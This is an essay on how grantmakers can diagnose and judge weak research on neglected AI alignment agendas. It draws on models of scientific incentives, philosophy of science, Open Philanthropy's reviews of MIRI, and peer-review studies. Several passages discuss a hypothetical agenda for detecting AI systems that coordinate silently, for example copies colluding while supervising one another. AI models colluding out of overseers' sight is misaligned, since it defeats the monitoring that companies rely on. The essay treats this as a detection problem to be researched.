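For example, suppose α is 0.4, power is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. Unbiased evaluators would accept 60% of Better candidates and 50% of Worse ones, so Better would slowly win. With the bias, Better wins only if it starts with more than 22% of the tenured scientists. If it starts with 10%, most candidates face a Worse evaluator, and 54% of Better candidates succeed, compared with 58% of Worse ones, so Better's share shrinks towards zero. Raising power to 0.57 would remove the danger.

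Scientists on both sides are equally biased toward tenure candidates who share their paradigm. Without that bias, weak tests would only slow progress. Akerlof and Michaillat found that the worse paradigm could still win in their model when a committee made the decisions, or when scientists who held the better paradigm trained more students.

Their historical cases show that power can be low for two reasons. Sometimes no good test exists. Few astronomers accepted that the Earth moves until Galileo's telescopes showed the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter, more than 60 years after Copernicus published. In other cases a test exists, but the people who control careers ignore it. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients who were bled early died 76% more often than those bled later. John Hughes Bennett in Edinburgh later treated 105 pneumonia patients without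 bleeding them, and none died, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. In 1942 a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients. Doctors advanced by showing they could carry out existing practice, so the evidence didn't affect who advanced.

Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that the model could also describe grants, since people who win grants go on to review other applicants. The model only partly fits a small alignment agenda. It has two paradigms, while the physicist's agenda has none, and with six researchers chance would matter more than the smooth trends in the equations. Alignment funding also comes from a few organisations rather than randomly chosen members of the field, which could make matters worse. If a single Worse evaluator judged every application in the example above, 52% of Better candidates and 60% of Worse ones would succeed,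 however many researchers already favoured Better. *Beetles*, Akerlof and Michaillat's earlier version of the paper, applies the same idea to hierarchical organisations and finds that people with the wrong beliefs can take over the top positions.

A grantmaker can look for weak tests by asking what researchers concluded the last time a result contradicted their theory. *Chasing the Ghost* argues that sepsis researchers kept blaming the design or conduct of their experiments, and so never had to give up the theory that an overactive immune response causes the disease. Any one of these explanations may be correct, but if researchers explain away every unwelcome result, the field has no working test of its theory.

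Funders can help by paying for the test before paying for more results. A biomedical researcher commenting on *The Median Researcher Problem* described years or even decades of building tools before a biological signal became obvious. Work on the physicist's agenda could begin with deliberately training pairs of AI systems to coordinate, so that everyone can try their detection methods on cases with a known answer. The test is useful only if the funder considers its results when renewing grants.

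Connecting the agenda to game theory would be even cheaper. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) explains that false claims eventually conflict with other things researchers know, which forces them to re-examine the claims, but work with a private vocabulary rarely conflicts with anything else they know.

### Careers that reward output over truth

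Good tests don't help much if researchers do better by avoiding them. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that methods can get worse even if every scientist is honest. Research methods vary, some lead to more publications and better jobs, and students copy the methods of successful supervisors. Those are the conditions for natural selection, and if careers depend on publications, selection favours the methods that produce more of them.

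In their simulation, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of recognising a true hypothesis, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Its false-positive rate is W ÷ (1 + (1 − W)e), so more effort reduces false positives. Effort also takes time, so a laboratory's chance of starting a study in a given period is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. After each period an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of the most successful of ten laboratories picked at random, with occasional small changes.

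Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at an effort of 75 and held power at 0.8. Effort fell almost to the minimum. Their formulas show why. Over 1,000 periods, with no replication, a laboratory would on average produce:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 625 | 1,000 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| True findings published | 50 | 80 |
| False findings published | 28 | 600 |

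The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much. It also publishes more true findings, but a reader would have to pick each one out from seven or eight false ones.

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories replicate published work, on terms that should have discouraged carelessness. Journals accepted every replication, a replication earned half as much as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly when half of all studies were replications. Frequent replication can make careful laboratories more successful on average, but some careless ones always escape detection. These become the most successful of all, and the next generation of laboratories copies their methods.

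*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a coding error in one part of the simulation, found by rewriting the program from its published description. When laboratories could change how often they replicated, replication rose slowly to about 8% of studies in the original program. In the corrected version it rose to nearly 100%, because journals would publish even a careless replication. It then fell again once careless new research was better rewarded. Effort ended as low as in the original. A funder who only pays for more replications could therefore get a lot of bad ones.

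Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a real but small effect, and this did not improve over the five decades, although statisticians complained about it throughout. Selection would produce this pattern, but widespread misunderstanding would too, so the empirical evidence is only suggestive.

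The conclusion depends on what laboratories can do to get ahead. In the model in Stewart and Plotkin's *The natural selection of good science* (2020), laboratories can also put effort into theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Careful work then survives in the model even without replication. An agenda with enough theory to rule out bad ideas in advance may therefore be less vulnerable to poor work.

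The simulation ran for a million periods, about 10,000 times the expected life of a laboratory, so it shows the direction of change but not how fast a real field would deteriorate. Selection has not had time to produce bad methods among six people writing nine papers. If career incentives explain their work, they probably brought habits from another field or knowingly gave funders what they wanted. The simulated laboratories also compete for journal space, whereas anyone can post a negative result on a blog. But Smaldino and McElreath think their conclusion holds as long as careless work is quicker, which is true almost everywhere. A funder who renews grants for whoever produced the most would then be selecting for careless work.

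Output is also becoming a worse guide to effort. Andrew Gelman observes in *I have seen the future of science* (2026) that, with chatbots and paper mills, writing and publishing another paper now takes almost no work. He had long thought that well-meant bad research was a bigger problem than fraud, but he now sees a growing motive for fraud.

To find out whether incentives are the cause, the funder can ask researchers in private what is wrong with their own papers. One commenter on *The Median Researcher Problem* recalled a researcher who, before the replication crisis, admitted that the work had a shaky foundation but said that this was how the game was played. Researchers who can list the flaws don't need training, so the funder should instead change the criteria for renewing grants, perhaps by judging only the paper each applicant considers best and by treating a clear negative result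 as a success.

### Researchers who work alone

Authors who cannot see the flaws in their work may never have had anyone to point them out. A doctoral student in physics learns what counts as a result from a supervisor and hears about mistakes from colleagues. Someone on an individual grant for a neglected agenda may have neither. Outside reviewers once compared the output of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group, to that of an unsupervised student.

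In a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a physics doctoral student said they had often taken on projects without the right background and worked them out, but had no ideas for AI research and expected to find some only by working with somebody for a while. Several people recommended MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and a commenter who helps run it called exposure to good mentors and critical peers incredibly valuable. Another thought MATS would push the student towards fashionable topics, and that $30,000 a year to think independently would be better.

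One side worried that an isolated researcher has no colleagues to catch errors, and the other that a mentor from a popular agenda might draw the researcher away from the neglected one. A supervisor from the adjacent field partly avoids both problems, because a game theorist can find the error in a proof and has no stake in which alignment agenda wins. Wentworth, who has tried training people, is more pessimistic about training in general and believes that nothing can replace years of technical study. If he is right, supervision would help the physicist more than someone who has just finished a first degree.

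Papers by isolated authors tend to contain mistakes that a colleague would catch in an afternoon, and the nine papers contain several. The funder can cheaply test whether isolation is the cause by paying a game theorist for two days to comment on the paper with the faulty proof, then reading the revision. If the author repairs the proof and sees which parts are routine, isolation caused much of the trouble. An author who cannot use the comments probably needs more help than a colleague can give.

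Supervisors may be harder to find than money. One commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* had heard in 2023 that wealthy donors were approaching AI safety professors who had no good way to spend the money. Another guessed that the professors had no room for more students, since otherwise they would already have admitted more. Using a grant to hire one of these professors may only take supervision away from another agenda.

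### A question with no good answer

Even good researchers get poor results on some questions. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) includes scenarios in which only one new hypothesis in a thousand is true. If careful researchers test a thousand such hypotheses with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, they will make on average about 0.8 true discoveries and 50 false ones, so fewer than 2% of their positive findings will be true. If one hypothesis in ten were true, 64% of the positive findings from the same methods would be true. A funder who looked only at the published record could easily mistake careful researchers testing unlikely hypotheses for careless ones.

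Parapsychology shows how long it can take to find out why a field's work is poor. A commenter on *The Median Researcher Problem* recounts that a 1968 experiment tested whether a person having an out-of-body experience could read a hidden number, and that one subject did. Later attempts failed, although the people making them seemed sincerely to expect success. The commenter admired the field for running the obvious experiment. But Tressoldi (2012), in *Replication Unreliability in Psychology*, examined four controversial phenomena, including perception at a distance, and found that most studies were too small to have much chance of detecting effects of the expected size. A believer could therefore blame almost any single failure on the size of the study.

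The existing work can look the same whether a question has no answer or the tests of it were weak, and the funder may have to pay for a strong test to find out which is true. The best evidence that a question has no answer is that able people, with good colleagues and no pressure to publish, have tried it with adequate tests and stopped for the same reason. A neglected agenda almost never has that evidence, because such people have not worked on it.

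When a research question has no answer, funders can still pay for a good explanation of why. For example, someone might be able to prove that two AI systems can coordinate without leaving any trace that an observer could detect. That proof would be worth far more than $120,000, because other researchers could stop looking for a general detector and look for another safeguard instead.

### Telling the causes apart

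The nine papers alone can't show why the work is poor, but the funder can begin with the cheapest checks. Talking to the authors and to anyone who left costs almost nothing, and a game theorist's comments on one paper cost a few days' pay. From what the funder knows so far, isolation is the most likely cause, because a colleague would have caught so many of the faults. The next most likely is weak tests, since nobody yet has a case of silent coordination to check a method against. Better colleagues would not remove that problem, so a grant that paid only for supervision might produce correct proofs from which nobody learns anything about AI systems.

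| Cause | Distinguishing sign | What money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people leave | Those who left did better work and would return on different terms | Pay for longer grants, and for written accounts of failed attempts |
| Results are hard to test | Researchers explain away every unwelcome result | Build test cases with known answers, and use the results in renewals |
| Careers reward output | Authors can list the flaws in their own papers | Judge one chosen paper, and reward clear negative results |
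| Researchers work alone | Authors improve their papers quickly after expert comments | Pay for supervisors and co-authors from the adjacent field |
| The question has no good answer | Able, well-supported people hit the same obstacle using adequate tests | Pay to establish why, then stop |

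## Judging an agenda apart from its record so far

Suppose the funder learns that the nine papers are poor mainly because their authors worked alone. Good colleagues would then improve the next nine, but the funder still wouldn't know whether nine good papers on silent coordination between AI systems would be worth having. Philosophers of science call this a question of pursuit-worthiness, which is whether an idea deserves further work rather than whether it is probably true.

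### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as true and build on it, and pursue it when they spend time working on it. Laudan thought they should accept whichever approach has solved the most important problems so far, but could reasonably pursue whichever is solving problems fastest, even if its total is still small. When Galileo began, Aristotle's physics explained far more than his did, but scientists still had good reason to work on Galileo's physics because it soon explained several things that Aristotle's could not.

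Accepting a method should require stronger evidence than funding research on it, because a mistake could do more harm. If an AI company accepts a faulty method for detecting coordination, it may deploy systems that are coordinating against it. If a funder pays for work on the same method and it fails, the loss is $120,000 and a year of the physicist's time. A funder who thinks the agenda has only a 5% chance of producing a working detector could still fund it if a detector would be worth more than 20 times the cost of the whole agenda.

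Laudan's rule is hard to apply to a neglected agenda, because six weak researchers can make progress on a good question look slow. It makes more sense to count progress per year of competent work. Suppose a good agenda of this kind yields, on average, one useful result for every two years of competent work, and results arrive at random. If the nine papers contain only one year of competent work in total, even a good agenda would have produced nothing useful 61% of the time, so the poor record is weak evidence against the question.

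### How long to be lenient

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to judge whole research programmes, which he defined as series of theories that share core assumptions. Researchers protect this core by adjusting their other assumptions. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if researchers only patch their theories to fit facts that others have already found.

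Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists should treat young programmes leniently, because a programme may need decades before its predictions start to succeed. One of his examples was William Prout, an English chemist who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, did not fit. Scientists learned only about a century later that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, so anyone who had rejected Prout's idea because of chlorine would have dropped an idea that was nearly right.

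Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend answered that leniency without a time limit excuses anything. If a programme that has been degenerating for ten years might recover in the eleventh, nobody ever has to give up, and any limit looks arbitrary because the recovery might come just after it. Lakatos accepted that nobody can prove a programme is finished. He thought a scientist could reasonably stay with a failing programme while admitting how badly it was doing, but that research foundations should refuse to fund it. He did not tell foundations how long to treat a programme as young.

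A funder can use the same arithmetic to set a date. If a good agenda produces a useful result every two years on average, five years of competent work without one would happen only 8% of the time, and eight years only 2%. The funder should count only years of competent work, so if an agenda has existed for 15 years but nobody able has worked on it, none of those years count. The funder also has to state the expected rate before the work starts. Otherwise, supporters of an agenda that has produced nothing can always say that results come slowly in their field.

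### Questions to put to an agenda

Lakatos's test needs some adapting, because a year of mathematics rarely predicts a new fact. The nearest equivalent is a result that helps with a problem its authors weren't trying to solve, or that people outside the agenda start to use. A grantmaker could ask:

1. If the research succeeded completely, who would do what differently?
2. What has to be true of future AI systems for that to matter?
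3. Could another approach, which already has money, make the result unnecessary?
4. When earlier work ran into trouble, did the researchers find something new, or did they just redefine their terms?
5. Which result should come next, how much competent work should it take, and would an outsider recognise it?
6. What would make the agenda's own supporters stop?

The physicist has a decent answer to the first question. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model could check whether they are coordinating before letting them supervise one another. This matters only if AI systems can coordinate without messages and companies can't prevent it by simpler means. The funder might think the first condition 40% likely and the second 50%. If there is also a 20% chance that a general detector is possible, the agenda has a 4% chance of delivering what she hopes for. Its history is discouraging, because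 every author has redefined "tacit agreement" and nothing has followed from the new definitions. But she can name a good next result, a method that can pick out, from a mixed set of systems, the pairs that were deliberately trained to coordinate.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, tried to answer similar questions about Agent Foundations, an agenda the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published in 2014. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spent years writing about the dangers of AI, and turned to technical research in 2013.

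Agent Foundations is research on how an ideal reasoner should think and decide when it is part of the world it is reasoning about, has limited computing power, and must reason about itself. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that the aim was to resolve confusions about ideas such as "alignment", so that the people who eventually build advanced AI can see the problem clearly. The research was not meant to tell engineers directly how to build a safe AI system.

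Much of the work concerned logical uncertainty, which one reviewer explained with the digits of pi. Nobody knows the 10^100th digit. A sensible person would say it has a one in ten chance of being a 7, but ordinary probability theory allows only a probability of zero or one, because mathematics already determines the digit. MIRI wanted a theory that would permit the sensible answer. It also studied reflective reasoning, as when a program must check that a new version of itself is safe before installing it. Gödel's theorems make this difficult because they limit what a logical system can prove about itself.

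Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate because MIRI was outside mainstream academia and had unusual priorities, and few people clearly had the background to judge its work. The foundation therefore asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would contribute.

The four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four works that existed in writing. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and wanted it kept confidential, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the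 agenda, especially its relevance to AI safety. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

The foundation judged relevance separately from progress. It asked the external reviewers how new, rigorous and difficult the results were, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. It left questions about AI risk to the advisors, who had to say whether each paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI, how much it helped, and whether another approach would do better. This division was sensible because a logician can judge a proof about self-reference without having a view on the future of AI.

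| Work | What it attempted | How reviewers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection paper | Build a proof system that can reason about its own proofs | Very favourable on quality, doubtful on relevance |
| Coherence paper | Give mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical links between them | Well written, but neither external reviewer was impressed |
| Delays paper | Learn to predict computations whose results arrive late | Little new, with gaps in the proofs |
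| Optimal predictors draft | Define a good approximate answer in terms of probability | Very mixed |
| Logical induction | Respect both logical links and observed patterns | No external review |

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer of the reflection paper guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Two reviewers of the delays paper disagreed widely about its difficulty, as reviewers often do, but neither was impressed. One thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write correct proofs in a month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

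Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but, apart from the reflection paper, unimpressive. After talking to its advisors, it compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. That fits the diagnosis that the researchers were working alone, though the comparison is only an impression from a conversation. Funders also can't infer MIRI's overall productivity from it, because the reviewers saw only a selection of papers, weighted towards newer staff.

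The advisors generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative".

### What the reviewers could not judge

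The external reviewers estimated how hard each result would be to reproduce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had argued before the reviews that difficulty was a poor guide. In comments included with Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, he wrote that progress in AI safety mostly meant conceptual clarity. He added that a technique usable in a safe AI system would probably have a very simple core, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think it obvious.

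This is possible, and it would explain why a valuable result might look easy. But many worthless results look easy too, so a funder who accepted the argument would need another way to tell the valuable ones from the worthless ones. One option is to wait and see who uses the idea. A quicker one is to give a relevant problem to several able newcomers, explain the idea to half of them, and compare the two groups' answers.

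The external reviewers also judged the coherence paper and the delays paper separately, although Soares had counted them as a single result. He agreed that neither was very compelling alone. The coherence paper gave a method for respecting logical links between statements, and the delays paper gave a method for learning patterns, such as that each digit turns up equally often in pi. MIRI was interested in the pair because the simple ways of achieving each seemed incompatible. One advisor noticed this and thought it might lead to useful work.

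More importantly, Soares thought he and the advisors disagreed mostly about matters outside the papers. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI people built first. A computer science professor can't settle either point by checking a proof, so the funder has to settle them by talking to the researchers, which is largely what Dewey's 100 hours were for.

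Few funders could do this for every applicant. At this year's pace of giving, a full-time grantmaker has to place at least $1.35 million every 100 hours. Spending 100 hours on the physicist's $120,000 request is hard to justify, but it is easier if the funder uses the findings for every later proposal on her agenda.

### Did MIRI's prediction protect it?

Before the external reviews, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict them. These are the chances that Soares gave for the external reviewers' opinions of the four written works:

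| Work | Bad | "Meh" | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection paper | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Coherence paper | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Delays paper | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Optimal predictors draft | 40% | 35% | 25% |

MIRI expected that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work than was available. If MIRI was right, bad reviews were weak evidence against its work. Suppose a funder gives the agenda a 30% chance of being good, and that 20% of able outsiders would be enthusiastic about a good agenda and 5% about a bad one. One unenthusiastic review would lower the funder's estimate only to about 27%.

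The prediction did leave MIRI open to being wrong, even though it sounds like an excuse prepared in advance. Soares wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delays result incorrect, apart from typos. One external reviewer then found several problems in the proofs and said that the results' validity could not be established, but suspected that the problems could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. He was also too pessimistic about the reflection paper, which received the good review he had thought only 10% likely.

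Soares made a more important prediction about the advisors. He would have been very surprised if one of them had understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the coherence paper, and still thought the paper had no bearing on the problem. That outcome would have counted heavily against MIRI. The advisor whose review of the paper is public was not optimistic about it, but also wasn't sure of understanding the result deeply enough to judge it with confidence. Even after Dewey's 100 hours, Open Philanthropy was not confident that it fully understood MIRI's research. So the review could have counted against MIRI, but it never quite provided the most useful test, which required an advisor who understood both the paper and MIRI's reasons for caring about the problem.

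A funder could arrange that test for the physicist. Before giving an opinion, the game theorist would write a page on why the physicist's problem matters and revise it until the physicist agreed it was accurate. If the game theorist still thought the work irrelevant, the physicist could not object that the reviewer had misunderstood it.

### Why the foundation paid anyway

MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy could have given it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Instead, it gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would show it saw substantial value in MIRI without endorsing MIRI's full plans.

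Some of the foundation's reasons for supporting MIRI were about the research. The foundation was unsure of its own assessment, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. If the research was better than it looked, support could do a lot of good, since traditional funders were unlikely to provide it. The foundation also expected MIRI to bring new researchers into the field without drawing them away from more useful jobs, and it valued having people look for ways that standard approaches could fail. Some of MIRI's staff were starting a second agenda, closer to machine learning, that might turn out better.

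Other reasons were about MIRI's past. It had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others were considering it, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Its senior staff had also given a lot of time to the review. These are fair reasons to fund an organisation, but they don't show that anyone should pursue its agenda, which weakens the case as evidence for funding doubtful agendas. The physicist has no such history, so only the reasons about the research could apply to her.

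Uncertainty alone can't justify a grant either, because every agenda that confuses its reviewers would then qualify. The foundation limited how long uncertainty could justify funding by planning a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research's relevance, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or new positive impact of some other kind. This was close to the time limit that Feyerabend had asked for, although "some other kind" is so broad that most active organisations could claim to meet the condition.

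### One very favourable review

Open Philanthropy made its reassessment early, and in October 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It gave two main reasons. It was less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had by then made several other grants in AI safety. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. Until then, it had found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

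Logical induction was the fifth result from 2016 and the only one without external review. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements, and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. MIRI (2016) had already told the reviewers that the coherence and delays papers led directly to it. In Lakatos's terms this was a good sign, because two unimpressive papers had led to something better.

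On the same invented numbers as before, a single enthusiastic review raises the chance that the agenda is good from 30% to 63%, a far larger change than an unenthusiastic review causes. But if the funder asked ten people and exactly one was enthusiastic, the chance falls from 30% to 27%. A funder that keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiastic reviewer for almost any agenda, so it needs to keep track of how many people it asked.

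The MIRI case lies somewhere between these examples. The 2016 reviewers had mostly read other papers, so a good review of a newer and stronger result still carries some weight. MIRI had also said in advance that this was its most impressive work, so the foundation did not pick it out afterwards. But the foundation had doubted the research's relevance as well as its quality, and a reviewer's excitement about the mathematics is mainly evidence of quality. On balance, its advisors' views still left it sceptical of the research's value. It concluded only that there was a more robust case that MIRI had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, and wrote that it would not generally make such a grant on one review alone.

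The review was a good reason to renew the grant and look at relevance again, but a weaker reason to commit for three years, well past the planned reassessment. Another year at $1.25 million would have kept MIRI growing while the foundation asked two or three similar researchers whether logical induction would matter for systems built with deep learning.

### What became of the agenda

Open Philanthropy's annual support for MIRI rose almost ninefold from 2016 to 2020, while its published case for the grants changed little after 2017. In February 2019 it recommended a two-year grant, which reached $2.65 million after a later addition. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation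 for a two-year grant of $7.7 million in 2020. Including money still due from 2019, MIRI (2020) expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, about 60% of its budget.

In 2017, MIRI started new research that involved much more software engineering. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network step by step during training. Soares wrote in 2018 that Agent Foundations was still a major focus, but that MIRI would not share the technical details of the newer work any time soon. He also wrote that nobody involved expected that work to be abandoned soon. The foundation could learn little about the newer work from the 2016 reviews, and outsiders could not review research that they weren't allowed to read.

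Two years later, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the new research had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. If the person leading a project, with full access to it, can't tell which explanation is right, an outside grantmaker should not expect to do so easily. The episode is also a reason to be wary of relying on researchers' confidence in their own agenda, though MIRI deserves credit for stopping the work and reporting the failure.

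This was not a verdict on Agent Foundations, since the public work MIRI found most interesting that year continued in the same spirit. That work included Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner is considering.

MIRI gave up its Agent Foundations team in 2024 because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. The researchers were to leave at the end of June and continue independently. MIRI (2024) praised their "stellar work" and said it had considered making them a separate group with its own restricted funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), Abram Demski, one of the researchers, reported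 having been out of a job for a little over a month, with no funding secured. The post also reported that the decision, and then applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of the year's research time.

By late 2025 MIRI was raising money on the strength of its governance research and a book about AI risk. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), one person asked which of MIRI's projects were big successes and how anyone could tell. An employee, speaking personally, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI, but cited no outside assessment. Nine years after the reviews, people still disagreed about what the agenda had achieved. The best evidence would be a list of researchers elsewhere who couldn't do their work without the agenda's ideas.

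In 2026, therefore, the organisation that created agent foundations has no team working on it, and the team's former members depend on the same small funders as the physicist. The 2016 judgment on relevance, which the foundation trusted least, has held up fairly well. The advisors thought the agenda was least likely to help with AI built by deep learning, which produced today's most capable systems. A former member applying for a grant now would have to show either that the ideas can help with deep-learning systems or that there is more time than MIRI's leaders believe.

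## Choosing reviewers and reading their scores

Few funders can spend 100 hours studying one agenda, so most will depend on reviewers. For the physicist's agenda, every available reviewer has a drawback. The six or so people who already work on it share its assumptions and would like to see it grow. A game theorist could check the proofs, but may lose patience with the agenda's invented terms before reaching the argument. A general grantmaker has no stake in the answer but can't follow the mathematics.

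### What to ask each reviewer

The funder can avoid part of the problem by asking each reviewer only about things that person is likely to know.

| Reviewer | Good questions | Should not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who works on the agenda | Has anyone tried this before? Does the applicant know where earlier attempts failed? | Whether the agenda deserves money |
| Expert from the adjacent field | Is the result correct? Is it already known? How hard was it? | Whether it matters for AI systems |
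| Alignment researcher outside the agenda | Who would act differently if this worked? Could another approach make it unnecessary? | Whether the proof is correct or new |
| General grantmaker | Can the applicant state the claim clearly? Have the specialists answered one another's objections? | Technical quality |

The funder should also ask for separate scores on correctness, novelty, relevance and competence. If a game theorist gives the physicist's writing sample a single score of 3 out of 10, the funder can't tell whether the proof is wrong, the theorem is already in a textbook, or the reviewer just disliked the missing citations.

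A single overall score can also hide a fatal weakness. A proposal that scores 9 for correctness, 6 for novelty, 9 for competence and 0 for relevance averages 6, even though its result would be useful to nobody. Low novelty is less serious, since an old result can still be useful. Open Philanthropy separated quality from relevance in a similar way when it reviewed MIRI.

### Close experts and novel ideas

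Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how reviewers' expertise affects the scores they give. They recruited 142 researchers at a US medical school to score 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each researcher scored 15 proposals chosen at random, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them. The team measured how close a reviewer's expertise was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

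On a ten-point scale, the reviewers closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Ranking the 150 proposals by their closest reviewers' scores alone moved them an average of 32 places. The most novel fifth of proposals also received lower scores, although a little novelty raised them.

Boudreau and colleagues think close experts give lower scores because they notice more faults. Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that closeness itself lowered the scores. The finding on novelty is weaker, because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to a proposal, and the experiment did not track what the research later achieved. Very novel proposals may really be worse on average. If they were long shots with a large possible benefit, one might expect reviewers to disagree about them more, but their scores were no more spread out than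 usual. The reviewers may also have missed the possible benefit.

A game theorist who gives the physicist's work a 5 and a biologist who gives it a 6 could therefore have the same opinion of it. The funder can check by sending the game theorist the physicist's paper and two others of known quality, all without authors' names, and comparing the three scores.

Insiders on a small agenda may instead be too lenient. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with the economist Danielle Li's study of NIH grant committees, where applicants who cited committee members were more likely to win funding. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together. Removing names would achieve little on an agenda with six authors, because they would recognise one another's notation.

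### How much reviewers agree

Reviewers with similar expertise also disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications using the NIH's procedure. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written criticisms. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the proposed research.

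Discussion can make reviewers on the same panel agree more without making different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. A funder should therefore collect scores before reviewers talk, and should not treat a unanimous panel as several independent opinions.

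Reviewers disagreed partly because they turned criticisms into scores differently. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers were consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. The funder could instead ask each reviewer to list the weaknesses and say how serious each one is, then score the proposals itself.

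The experiment probably makes reviewers look worse than they are. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH eventually funded every one of the proposals, some at once and others after revision, so they covered only a narrow range of quality. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) uses data on complete sets of applications to show that measuring reviewers' agreement on only a subset of similar quality will often produce an estimate of zero. Similarly, music teachers who all prefer a professional violinist to a beginner may still disagree about two professionals.

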